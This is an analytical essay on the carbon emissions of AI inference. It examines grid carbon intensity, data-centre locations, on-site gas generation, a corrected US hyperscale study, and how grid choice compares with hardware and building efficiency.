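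The United States has 27 grid regions, whose borders don't follow state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes averages for states too, but Gröger and Behrens warn that these can be wrong for a particular building. In north-central Wyoming, for example, a data centre may draw on either of two regions, one twice as carbon-intensive as the other.

Carbon intensity also changes through the day, especially where there is a lot of solar power, as in California. A hypothetical grid might always get 20% of its electricity from wind, with gas supplying the other 80% at midnight, and solar supplying 50% and gas 30% at noon. With the values in the first table, its intensity is about 320 g/kWh at midnight and 150 g/kWh at noon. The same answer from the same chip therefore has more than twice the footprint at midnight, a difference as large as that between many countries.

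Batteries reduce this variation by storing midday solar power for the evening. Batteries installed worldwide in 2025 can move 14% of that year's new solar generation to other hours, according to Ember. In Chile and Australia, the figure is over 50%.

The annual average carbon intensity of the grid is fairly accurate for a whole data centre, because data centres draw nearly constant power around the clock and clean and dirty hours largely balance out over a year. It is less accurate for a service whose users mostly ask questions at the same time of day. The average can also be off because cooling takes more electricity on hot days, when the grid may be cleaner or dirtier than usual.

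A grid's emissions also depend on the season and the weather. Solar panels generate less in winter, and a dry year reduces hydropower. The IEA says heat waves, cold spells and low water can raise emissions in a single year. A company that reports with last year's average may therefore be using a figure from a year of unusually good or bad weather. Even an hourly average isn't the same as the marginal emission rate.

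### Where the world's data centres are

Gröger and Behrens start from a commercial database of about 6,700 data centres and scale their electricity use to the IEA's world total of 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The United States uses 247 TWh (51%), Europe 86 TWh and China 43 TWh. France, Sweden and Norway together use about 16 TWh, or 3% of the world total, so very little of the world's computing runs on Europe's cleanest grids.

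All these data centres together emit an estimated 170 million tonnes of CO2e. Dividing that by their electricity use gives 350 g/kWh, about a quarter below Ember's world average, mainly because so much of the capacity is in the United States and rather little is in India or on other coal-heavy grids. The result is close to the 345 g/kWh that Google reported for the grids behind its own data centres in 2024. But the database leaves out many sites, and in Germany it seems to cover only about half of the actual electricity use. If it misses more sites in China than elsewhere, the true average is higher than 350 g/kWh.

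Gröger and Behrens give emissions of 263 g in Europe, 414 g in the United States and 695 g in China for each kilowatt-hour used by computing equipment. The European figure is 36% lower than the American one, which is 40% lower than the Chinese. For most countries, they use Ember's carbon intensities for 2025, but for the United States they use EPA figures for 2023, which cover emissions at power plants but not those from gas wells, pipelines and coal mines. American emissions from electricity rose by 4.3% in 2025, according to the IEA, because power stations burned more coal. The earlier year and the narrower scope probably both make the United States look somewhat cleaner than it would on the same basis as Europe.

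A continental average is a poor guide to the electricity a particular data centre uses. Germany, at 430 g, is slightly above the US average, and Poland and Serbia (911 g) are far above it. Within the United States, Ohio is at 640 g and West Virginia at 1,171 g. By this measure, moving computing from an average American site to Frankfurt would not make its electricity supply any cleaner.

### Do American data centres use dirtier electricity than average?

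Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied the largest US sites in more detail in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They started with a list of 675 hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies use, and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and building maps. Of these, 142 are in Virginia, 56 in Oregon and 38 in Ohio. The Virginia sites use about a quarter of the electricity consumed by all 403.

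To estimate each site's annual electricity use, the team multiplied its maximum power by the hours in a year and by 0.58, their central assumption for the share of that power it draws on average. They then assigned each site to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand in one part of the grid. Using EPA data for 2023, they divided the data centres' demand in each area among all its power plants in proportion to how much each plant generated.

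The total is 82 TWh for the year to April 2025, or 68 to 99 TWh under other assumptions about average power. This uncertainty affects the total emissions but not the carbon intensity, since a site that draws twice the power gets it from the same mix of power plants.

The preprint, from June 2026, put the average carbon intensity of this electricity at 545 g CO2/kWh, about 48% above the US average of 370 g. It also estimated that 90% of the demand was in areas with dirtier electricity than the national average. These figures don't fit the fuel shares in the same preprint, which weakens their support for the idea that data centres cluster on dirty grids.

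PJM, the balancing authority for Virginia, Ohio and several neighbouring states, shows the problem most clearly. The preprint gives PJM an intensity of 535 g/kWh, with 13.8% of its electricity from coal, 45.5% from gas and most of the rest from nuclear power. American coal plants typically emit around 1,000 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and gas plants around 430 g. The weighted average is then:

*0.138 × 1,000 + 0.455 × 430 = about 335 g/kWh*

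Different emission factors can't account for the gap. Even if all the coal were lignite, the dirtiest kind (1,119 g), and all the gas were burned in inefficient single turbines (551 g), the result would be only about 410 g, including life-cycle emissions.

The likely explanation is in a note on the preprint's data, which calls PJM's figure a "combustion CI", short for carbon intensity. The EPA data allow two different averages:

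*total output rate = emissions ÷ all electricity generated*

*combustion output rate = emissions ÷ electricity generated by burning fuel*

The figure of 535 g per kilowatt-hour leaves nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power out of the denominator, so it applies only to PJM's fossil-fuel plants. Fossil fuels supply about 60% of PJM's electricity. Multiplying 535 g by 0.60 gives 321 g per kilowatt-hour of all electricity, close to the 335 g calculated from the fuel shares.

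The same mistake would explain why the preprint's figure for Oregon is so high, at 440 g/kWh. That is about what a gas plant emits, but many of Oregon's data centres are in the area of the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells mostly hydropower, so the figure should be much lower. The mistake would also explain why 90% of demand seemed to be in areas with dirtier electricity than average. Almost any group of fossil plants emits more than 370 g for each kilowatt-hour it generates, even in areas that also have a lot of hydro or nuclear power.

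Figures for Texas support the same conclusion. The preprint again gives 535 g/kWh, while Gröger and Behrens, who also use EPA data for 2023, give 468 g per kilowatt-hour used by computing equipment. Their figure includes the building's overhead, so the grid's own intensity must be lower, at roughly 335 to 357 g/kWh with the PUEs they assume where data are missing. For the two studies to agree, the buildings would need a PUE below 0.9, which is impossible because PUE can't be less than 1. Gröger and Behrens also don't list Virginia, the state with the largest data-centre demand, among those above the US average.

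*Nature Sustainability* published a revised version with very different results on 16 November 2026. Dominici's *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026) summarises the new findings, and EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) gives the new carbon intensity.

| | Preprint, June 2026 | Published version, November 2026 |
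|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 82 TWh | 82 TWh |
| Share from fossil fuels | 54% | 54% |
| CO2 emissions | 45 million tonnes | 25.7 million tonnes |
| Average carbon intensity | 545 g/kWh | 314 g/kWh |
| US average for comparison | 370 g/kWh | 348 g/kWh |
| Difference from US average | 48% above | 10% below |
| Demand in areas dirtier than the US average | 90% | about 25% |

The electricity use and the fossil share are the same in both versions, so the lower emissions must come from a lower emission rate per kilowatt-hour. Switching from the combustion rate to the total rate would have this effect. Multiplying 545 g by the fossil share of 54% gives 294 g. The published figure is a little higher, as expected if the areas with the dirtiest fossil plants also depend most on fossil power.

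Older data also make the new figure of 314 g/kWh more plausible. An earlier study, which Guidi and colleagues cite, found 10.5 million tonnes of emissions from 22.85 TWh in 2018, or about 460 g/kWh. The preprint's 545 g/kWh would mean that data centres' electricity had become dirtier since then, whereas the new figure would mean that it had become about a third cleaner. The two studies cover different sets of buildings, so the size of this change is uncertain.

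The claim that American data centres use electricity 48% dirtier than average should therefore be dropped. The published estimate is 10% below the average, a gap small enough that different sites or a different year could change it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie still uses the old claim to advertise *Decarbonising data centres*, citing an estimated 548 kg per megawatt-hour (548 g/kWh), "48% above the grid average".

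Emissions of 25.7 million tonnes are still about equal to Denmark's. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that the study's conclusions were realistic (*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, WGAU, 2026). Differences between sites also remain large. Dominici writes that a unit of electricity in Wyoming had more than twice the carbon of one in Oregon, which follows from the data. The data don't support the further claim that location shapes a data centre's climate impact "almost as much as what it does", because the team couldn't see what the computers in each building were doing.

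### Gas plants on data centre sites

All these averages assume that a data centre takes its electricity from the grid, but some new ones don't. A large AI data centre can need several hundred megawatts or more, and connecting it to the grid may take longer than building a gas plant next to it. Engineers call such a plant behind-the-meter generation because its electricity reaches the data centre without passing through the grid's meter. A data centre could therefore run on gas even in a region with a clean grid. Guidi and colleagues note that their EPA data may not fully cover behind-the-meter plants.

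The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs 56 gas turbines to supply its two Colossus data centres, according to Gröger and Behrens. They calculate emissions of 727 g CO2e for each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment, compared with 396 g if the electricity came from Tennessee's grid. That raises annual emissions by 84%, from 1 million tonnes to 1.8 million. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the turbine figure includes gas extraction and the EPA-based grid figure doesn't. If only combustion is counted for both, the increase is about 68%. Directly connected onshore wind farms would emit about 57,000 tonnes for the same amount of electricity, though wind is intermittent and the calculation leaves out batteries.

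Emissions depend considerably on the type of gas plant. A single turbine, like those in Memphis, lets its hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to drive a second turbine and emits 394 g per kilowatt-hour instead of 551 g, but takes longer to build.

Whether on-site gas emits more than the grid depends on where the data centre is. With a PUE of 1.36, an on-site combined-cycle plant emits 536 g for each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment. Wyoming's grid average is 1,077 g on the same measure, so a data centre there could halve its operational emissions by burning its own gas. In Germany, where the grid figure is 430 g, the same plant would raise emissions by a quarter. E.ON is building a 61-megawatt gas plant for a data centre in Frankfurt.

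Techstrong IT's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 gigawatts (GW) of announced behind-the-meter generation for US data centres, of which about 2 GW is operating. For comparison, US data centres used 247 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 28 GW. Their use would have to more than triple before they needed all the announced capacity, so many of these projects may never be built.

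GW Ranch, an unbuilt project in Pecos County, Texas, has a permit for 7.65 GW of gas capacity. If it ran at full power all year with combined-cycle plants, it would emit about 26 million tonnes of CO2e, roughly as much as the published estimate for all 403 hyperscale sites. It would probably emit less in practice, because operators keep some capacity in reserve. New gas-powered AI data centres across the US could add hundreds of millions of tonnes in the coming years, according to *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* (Feldscher, 2026).

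National averages could become a worse guide to the electricity AI uses than they are now. The IEA expects the carbon intensity of US electricity to fall by 3.2% a year until 2030, while Gröger and Behrens expect the carbon intensity of American data centres to rise. Both forecasts could be right if grids become cleaner and more data centres stop relying on them.

When a data centre generates its own power, a request's emissions are calculated using the carbon intensity of the on-site plant instead of the grid's. An answer that uses 0.24 Wh, including building overhead, would emit about 0.13 g with single gas turbines and 0.07 g on Tennessee's grid. Users can't tell which figure applies, because they can't see which building answered them or where it got its power. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary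 pledge for data centres to use clean energy and be more open about their power use and emissions, WGAU reported.

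## What changes when the same model runs on a different grid?

Moving a request to another grid, with the same hardware and a similar building, multiplies its operational emissions by the ratio of the new grid's carbon intensity to the old one's. Researchers first used this calculation to advise people where to train models, because a training job can run for weeks and nobody is waiting for a reply.

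### From training to inference

In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) presented an online calculator for training emissions. The user enters the region, GPU type and training time, and the calculator multiplies the estimated energy by the region's average carbon intensity. By their figures, location alone could change emissions by a factor of 40, from 20 g/kWh in Quebec to 820 g/kWh in a place that relies entirely on fossil fuels. They warned that the world as a whole couldn't cut its emissions 40-fold this way, because if most people chose clean locations, the servers there would fill up and the remaining jobs would run elsewhere. They left inference for later work.

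Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of ML*, calculated that a job in Estonia, where electricity came mostly from oil shale, would emit up to 30 times as much as the same job in Quebec. To illustrate the effect on inference, they ran two translation models 1,000 times each, measured the electricity used and calculated the emissions on several grids. Choosing the more efficient model cut emissions by 0.09 g in Quebec and 3.04 g in Estonia. But they recommended moving only training, because they assumed that a translation service, which has to respond quickly, couldn't move to a distant region. For such services, they advised companies to run more efficient models instead.

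Later writers dropped that restriction. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, cites the 30-fold difference as a reason to send inference to cleaner regions. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, write that the same workload can emit over ten times as much on a coal-dominated grid as on one with hydro or nuclear power, and Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* gives a factor of up to 24. Each factor is one grid's carbon intensity divided by another's, so it can be calculated without an experiment. The factors differ mainly because the writers chose different pairs of grids.

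Real jobs usually differ in energy use as well as in grid. According to figures that Bahi and colleagues collected, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2e, while training BLOOM, which is about the same size, took 433 MWh and emitted 24.7 tonnes. GPT-3 emitted about 22 times as much because it used about 3 times the energy and each MWh produced about 7.5 times the emissions. The emissions per MWh differ because BLOOM was trained in France, while the GPT-3 estimate assumes average US electricity.

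Research on training has not shown that the grid matters more than everything else. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found that good practice could cut the energy of training by up to 100 times and its emissions by up to 1,000 times. These totals are consistent with the factors in Johnson's summary of an earlier paper by Patterson's group: up to 10 from a leaner model design, 5 from better chips, 2 from a better data centre and 10 from a cleaner location. The first three multiply to 100, and location brings the total to 1,000. The maximum factor for location is therefore twice that for chips and equal to that for model design. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025), a study of software that suggests products or films, reports a smaller gap between location and hardware: a factor of 12 between electricity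 in Sweden and in Asia, and up to 10 between types of hardware.

### The same code on two machines

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the claim on inference by comparing Alberta and Ontario, using open models small enough for a developer to run locally. They gave 150 short Python problems to eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and asked each to reason step by step before writing the code. The machine in Alberta had an Nvidia A100 GPU, and the one in Ontario had an Nvidia L40S. CodeCarbon metered the electricity use of both machines and applied a fixed carbon intensity for each province.

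| Average per problem | Alberta (A100) | Ontario (L40S) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 58.7% | 58.3% | −0.7% |
| Tokens | 561 | 601 | +7.2% |
| Energy (Wh) | 0.297 | 0.634 | +113.5% |
| Carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | 627 | 65 | −89.6% |
| Emissions (g CO2e) | 0.186 | 0.041 | −78% |

The models did equally well on both machines. The Ontario machine used 2.135 times as much energy, so its emissions relative to the Alberta machine's were:

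*2.135 × (65 ÷ 627) = 0.22*

The machine and the grid changed together, so we can't tell from the 78% reduction alone how much each contributed. We can separate their effects with the formula, because emissions are energy multiplied by a constant.

| Emissions per problem (g CO2e) | On Alberta's grid | On Ontario's grid |
|---|---|---|
| A100 machine | 0.186 | 0.019 |
| L40S machine | 0.40 | 0.041 |

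Moving either machine from Alberta to Ontario cuts its emissions by 90%. Replacing the L40S machine with the A100 machine cuts emissions by 53% in either province. Al Mamun and colleagues give every value in this table except the lowest, which is for the A100 machine in Ontario.

The factor of 2.1 applies only to these two machines, and another pair of chips could have given a much smaller or larger ratio. The L40S is the newer chip, but it loads data from its memory at little more than half the A100's speed, which slows text generation. It also has a higher rated power, 350 W compared with the A100's 250 W. The factor of 9.6 between the grids comes from two constants in CodeCarbon, so it isn't a finding of the experiment.

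Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that the grid often outweighs hardware efficiency "by an order of magnitude", but in their data the ratio between the grids is 4.5 times the ratio between the machines.

The choice of model and the way it was prompted also made a large difference. Average emissions per problem ranged from 0.031 to 0.763 g across the 11 models tested first, apparently all on the Alberta machine. That is a factor of 25, although some of the smallest models rarely produced usable code. Having a model write five solutions and pick the most common one took 5.3 times as much energy as asking once, and solved 64% of the problems instead of 62%. A developer in Ontario who uses the five-solution method emits 0.26 g per problem, more than the 0.21 g emitted by a developer in Alberta who asks once.

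### Alberta after coal

CodeCarbon's value for Alberta, 627 g/kWh, is out of date. It is close to the grid's average carbon intensity in late 2019, which was 630 g. The average fell from 810 g in 2015 to 390 g in 2025, according to the *Wholesale Market Report* (2026) from the Alberta MSA, which monitors the province's electricity market. Coal supplied half of the province's electricity in 2015, but the last coal plants had closed or switched to gas by mid-2024. Gas now supplies 76% of the electricity, and wind and solar supply 19%. *Provincial and Territorial Energy Profiles*, from Canada's energy regulator, gives a figure of 470 g for 2022, which fits the same decline.

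The MSA calls its estimate indicative because it relies on public information about the plants and doesn't collect precise emissions data. The estimate also leaves out imports, but this hardly matters for 2025, when Alberta exported more electricity than it imported. Cogeneration plants create a bigger uncertainty. They supply 40% of the electricity but also provide heat, for example to oil sands operations, so the average depends on how the analyst divides their emissions between the two.

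With the new value for Alberta and the old one for Ontario, the result is:

*2.135 × (65 ÷ 390) = 0.36*

The Ontario machine's emissions are then 64% lower instead of 78%. The absolute difference shrinks by about half, from 0.145 to 0.075 g per problem.

Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that their carbon intensity figures are old. They estimate that live data for 2026 would cut the Alberta emissions by about 31%, which implies roughly 430 g/kWh and a 68% advantage for Ontario. They correctly add that the error doesn't affect their comparisons of models and prompting methods, since every result on a single machine changes by the same factor. The comparison between the provinces does change, because Alberta's electricity is now much cleaner than the figure they used.

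The two intensities probably also cover different emissions. CodeCarbon assigns 29 g/kWh to nuclear power and 26 g/kWh to hydropower, which must be life-cycle values because neither burns fuel. The MSA's figure seems to cover only emissions from the power plants. Adding 46 g per kilowatt-hour of gas-fired electricity, to account for emissions from supplying the gas, raises Alberta's intensity to about 425 g/kWh and Ontario's advantage to 67%.

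Ontario's 65 g is also a fixed value, and Henderson and colleagues listed only about 45 g for the province. The Ontario machine has lower emissions at either value, because with Alberta at 390 g, Ontario's grid only has to stay below 183 g/kWh (390 divided by 2.135). Even in Alberta's cleanest hour of late 2025, when its grid fell to 250 g, the Ontario machine at 65 g would have emitted 44% less. Its advantage therefore looks secure, though the size depends heavily on the year of the data.

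### One request in four places

Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) compares the emissions from a typical request in four places, keeping the hardware the same. The request goes to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 5,000 prompt tokens and 387 output tokens and uses about 4 Wh. Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs open models for customers, worked with the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) and two non-profits, WattTime and Klimatkollen, in a partnership announced in SEI's *New collaboration about the true carbon impact of AI* (2026).

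Berget AI publishes the total for each place and says that manufacturing the hardware accounts for 89% of the Swedish total, or about 0.34 g. Since the hardware is identical everywhere, subtracting 0.34 g from each of the other totals leaves the part that comes from electricity.

| Place | Carbon intensity used (g CO2e/kWh) | Total per request (g CO2e) | From manufacturing (g CO2e) | From electricity (g CO2e) |
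|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ireland | 224 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 337 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| Texas | 333 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

Germany and Texas have almost the same carbon intensity, but the electricity for a request emits about a third more in Texas because of cooling. *We open source our CO₂ emissions*, Berget AI's guide to the method, explains that the company estimates PUE from the regional climate and doesn't measure it in each data centre. It assumes about 1.15 in the Nordic countries, where outside air can cool the servers for most of the year, and up to 1.8 in hot climates. If Texas has a PUE of 1.8, the totals imply about 1.35 for Germany.

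A PUE of 1.8 is high for a new data centre, even in Texas, compared with the Uptime Institute's average of 1.52. With a PUE of 1.3, which is routine for large new sites, the Texas total would fall to about 2.4 g, slightly below Germany's. Gröger and Behrens found a difference of only 9% between Texas and Germany per kilowatt-hour of computing, so most of the gap in Berget AI's figures comes from the assumed PUE.

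The guide's adjustment for time of day is also crude. The calculator raises every region's average by 15% in the daytime and lowers it by 30% at night, and Berget AI concludes that moving a request to the night cuts its emissions by roughly 30%. On a grid with a lot of solar power, moving requests to the night could raise emissions.

### Why the total differs only 8.5-fold

Texas's carbon intensity is 42 times Sweden's in this calculation. The difference in PUE multiplies that gap by nearly 1.6, so the electricity for the same request emits about 65 times as much in Texas. The total footprint differs far less because the 0.34 g from manufacturing is the same in both places. Manufacturing accounts for most of the footprint in Sweden and about a tenth of it in Texas.

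The estimate that a request in Texas emits 8.5 times as much as one in Sweden depends heavily on the figure for manufacturing emissions. Berget AI assumes about 1,000 kg per GPU, including a share of the rest of the server, and spreads this over five years. It puts the uncertainty at 30–50%. If manufacturing emissions were 50% lower, the ratio would be 14, and if they were 50% higher, it would be 6. Berget AI counts refurbished hardware as having no embodied emissions, so the ratio for that hardware would be 65, the same as for electricity alone.

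The manufacturing share also looks too high for a busy server. A thousand kilograms spread over five years is 23 g per hour, so 0.34 g corresponds to 53 seconds of one GPU's time. Using 4 Wh in that time means averaging about 270 W, barely more than the 236 W that Berget AI measured on an idle GPU of the same type, Nvidia's B300. If the GPU drew 800 W, it would use the same energy in a third of the time, and the manufacturing share would fall to about 0.11 g. Running the model in Texas would then emit 19 times as much as running it in Sweden.

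### A life-cycle value for Sweden

The Swedish figure is the least well supported of the four carbon intensities. Berget AI attributes the 8 g/kWh to the IEA, whose averages count only emissions from burning fuel. But in the guide, it says the electricity under its fossil-free contracts has a carbon intensity of about 2.5 g/kWh, which it raised to 8 g/kWh to allow for transmission losses and life-cycle effects. The two accounts can't both be right, and the second starts from purchased power, although the company describes its figures as location-based.

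A life-cycle average for Sweden should be higher. Using Gröger and Behrens's values, a grid with 40% hydropower, 30% nuclear, 25% wind and 5% biomass would have an intensity of about 14 g/kWh, even though it burns no fossil fuel. Allianz puts Sweden under 30 g/kWh, and *Green Recommender Systems* uses 45 g/kWh. The request in Sweden would emit 0.49 g in total at 30 g/kWh and 0.57 g at 45 g/kWh.

The Texas figure needs the same correction, because the EPA value leaves out emissions from supplying gas. Adding roughly 30 g/kWh raises the Texas total to about 3.5 g, which is six to seven times Sweden's total, down from 8.5 times. The ratio for electricity alone falls much further, from about 65 to between 13 and 20. Germany's value, from Ember, already includes life-cycle emissions, so the published figures make Germany look slightly worse than it should compared with the other places.

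Berget AI corrected its figures on the day of publication. The version it had sent to journalists in advance gave 1.2 g for Ireland, 2.1 g for Germany and 3.9 g for Texas, ten times the Swedish value. After a check of the grid data, it raised the Irish and German figures and lowered the Texas one. The next day, *De visar utsläppen för varje AI-fråga* (Kjellén, 2026) still reported the tenfold difference in the Swedish business press.

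Berget AI sells inference in Sweden and has an interest in the result. In its guide, it urges buyers to demand that contracts state where the servers are. Its assumptions of a high PUE for Texas and a low carbon intensity for Sweden favour its product, while the large share it assigns to manufacturing works against it. The code is public, so anyone can change these assumptions. Berget AI also warns that using marginal emission rates may significantly change the Swedish figures. It doesn't rank the grid as the most important factor. By its calculation, answering a short question in Sweden produces about nine times as many emissions with Kimi K3 as with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model.

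### Adding manufacturing to the Canadian comparison

Al Mamun and colleagues left out manufacturing, but Berget AI's figure of 1,000 kg per GPU allows a rough estimate. If the A100 machine in Alberta draws 300 W while working and the L40S machine in Ontario draws 400 W, one problem takes 3.6 seconds in Alberta and 5.7 seconds in Ontario. Manufacturing then adds about 0.023 g per problem in Alberta and 0.036 g in Ontario. With Alberta's grid at 390 g/kWh, the totals for electricity and manufacturing are 0.139 g in Alberta and 0.077 g in Ontario.

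Counting manufacturing emissions reduces Ontario's advantage from 64% to about 45%, because they nearly double the footprint on the clean grid but add only a fifth on the other. This assumes that both GPUs run continuously for five years. Research machines are often idle, which would increase the manufacturing emissions attributed to each problem.

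## When does efficiency matter more than the grid?

Ontario's grid was clean enough to make up for a machine that used more than twice as much electricity as the one in Alberta. If Ontario's carbon intensity had been as high as half of Alberta's, the Ontario machine would have emitted 7% more than the Alberta one. A less efficient machine on a cleaner grid emits less only if the ratio between the grids' carbon intensities is larger than the ratio between the machines' electricity use.

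### The break-even condition

Suppose site A is on the cleaner grid and site B is more efficient. By the formula for operational emissions, site B emits less if:

*energy at B × PUE at B × intensity at B < energy at A × PUE at A × intensity at A*

Dividing both sides by B's energy, B's PUE and A's intensity puts the efficiency terms on the left and the grids on the right:

*(energy at A ÷ energy at B) × (PUE at A ÷ PUE at B) > intensity at B ÷ intensity at A*

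The more efficient site emits less carbon when its energy advantage is larger than the ratio of the two grids' carbon intensities. If its grid is three times as carbon-intensive as the other site's, it has to do the same work with less than a third of the electricity.

For example, a company might have an older site in Germany with Nvidia H100 GPUs and a newer one in Poland with B200s, the next generation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that a B200 typically needs 35% less energy than an H100 for the same text. The PUEs in the table are invented but ordinary, and the intensities are the approximate national averages given earlier.

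| | German site | Polish site | Ratio | Ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment energy (Wh) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.22 |
| Carbon intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | 320 | 570 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| Emissions per request (g CO2e) | 0.090 | 0.089 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The two sites emit almost exactly the same. Poland's dirtier grid cancels out the better chips and the better building.

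The number of grams the grid accounts for depends on whether the grid is changed before or after the chips and building. Putting the German site on the Polish grid would add 0.070 g. Giving the German site the better chips and building first would cut its emissions to 0.050 g, and switching to the Polish grid would then add only 0.039 g.

Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so a factor of 8 is three doublings and a factor of 1.78 is 0.83. Here the grid raises emissions by 0.83 doublings, while the chips lower them by 0.62 and the building by 0.22, whatever order the company makes the changes in. Ignoring direction, the grid accounts for 50% of the total, the chips for 37% and the building for 13%.

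These shares apply only to this pair of sites. If the older site had the same chips and buildings but drew power from a grid like France's, at 33 g/kWh, the grid's share would be 83%, compared with 75% in the Canadian comparison.

### Measured gains from new chips

Bernhard measured the smallest gain from a new generation of chips. The test ran Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. At full load, the A100 used 0.123 J per output token and the H100 used 0.104 J, so the older chip used 1.18 times as much energy. With few requests, it used only 1.04 times as much. Even at full load, running the H100 on a grid that emits a fifth more carbon per unit of electricity would cancel out its gain.

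The H200 has the same type of processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that the H200 used 16–39% less energy per token than the H100 on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The saving was smallest for the largest model with 16 requests at once. The test used very short answers, which make the fixed energy of handling a request a larger share of the total, so a busy service with longer answers would probably save less than 39%.

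In the broadest comparison, Chung and colleagues measured GPU energy for 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s, using the kind of serving software that commercial providers use. To compare the chips fairly, they limited the typical wait between tokens to 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds and used each chip's most efficient configuration within that limit. The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons for language models. The median saving was 35%, but the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

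Much of this range has to do with memory. An H100 has 80 GB and a B200 has 180 GB, so a B200 can hold a large model and still have room for many requests at once. The 82% saving was on Qwen 3 235B, one of the larger models tested. The B200 did worst when answers had to come quickly. Under the 50-millisecond limit, two H100s running a 30-billion-parameter model could handle 128 requests at once, while one B200 could handle only 64, and the H100s used less energy per token.

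A newer chip can also be slower. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, compared the B200 with the B300, a later version with more memory and a rated power of 1,100 W instead of 1,000 W. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, eight B200s generated about 11,000 tokens per second and eight B300s about 9,000 or slightly fewer. The paper doesn't give the power draw for this test, but a B300 would have needed to draw about 20% less power than a B200 to match its energy per token.

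Some of that gap may come from software that isn't yet tuned for the B300. Zand and colleagues tested two clusters with identical B300s. On a smaller model, one cluster took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce the first token. They attribute the delay to an unfinished development version of the serving software, though someone who tested only the slower cluster might have blamed the chip.

### Claims per megawatt

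Much larger factors appear in announcements about the newest hardware, which usually give tokens per second per megawatt, based on the power a data centre must set aside for the equipment. Measured energy per token comes from power readings on the chips during the test. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two are not interchangeable. Emissions depend on the electricity a data centre actually uses, which can be far less than the power set aside. In the image-recognition tests by Zand and colleagues, the B300 drew between 36% and 95% of its rated power.

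The first results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran the model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack. It reportedly produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, a rack of Blackwell chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out that the GB200 results were from 2025, on software that was by then a year old. It compares Vera Rubin instead with July 2026 results for the GB300, the later Blackwell rack, and finds an advantage of about twofold at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about fourfold at 200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball work for SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the InferenceX benchmark, and had not verified CoreWeave's data.

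The speed chosen for the comparison matters because a system can answer very quickly only by handling few requests at once. At 300 tokens per second, the GB300 is close to its limit, and the ratio jumps to 5.4. A claim of "up to" some factor usually refers to a point like this. NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second. That figure comes from NVIDIA's own measurements, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed when the figure was published.

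NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* uses InferenceX data to report that the GB300 delivers up to 10, 20 or 25 times the performance per watt of Hopper, the H100's generation, depending on the model. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) criticises an even larger comparison, a factor of 50, in which the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and predicted several tokens at a time while Hopper used 8-bit numbers. AMD sells competing chips, but the objection is fair because using fewer bits reduces the data to be moved and can also make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of one open model scored 5.5 points lower on a maths test than 16-bit versions.

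The large factors may still be possible for very large models. The models in NVIDIA's comparison are much bigger than most of those Chung and colleagues tested, and the largest saving Chung and colleagues found, a factor of 5.6, was also on a very large model. If a service achieved a factor of 25 by replacing old servers with GB300s, that would exceed the ratio of 20 between India's grid and a French-style one.

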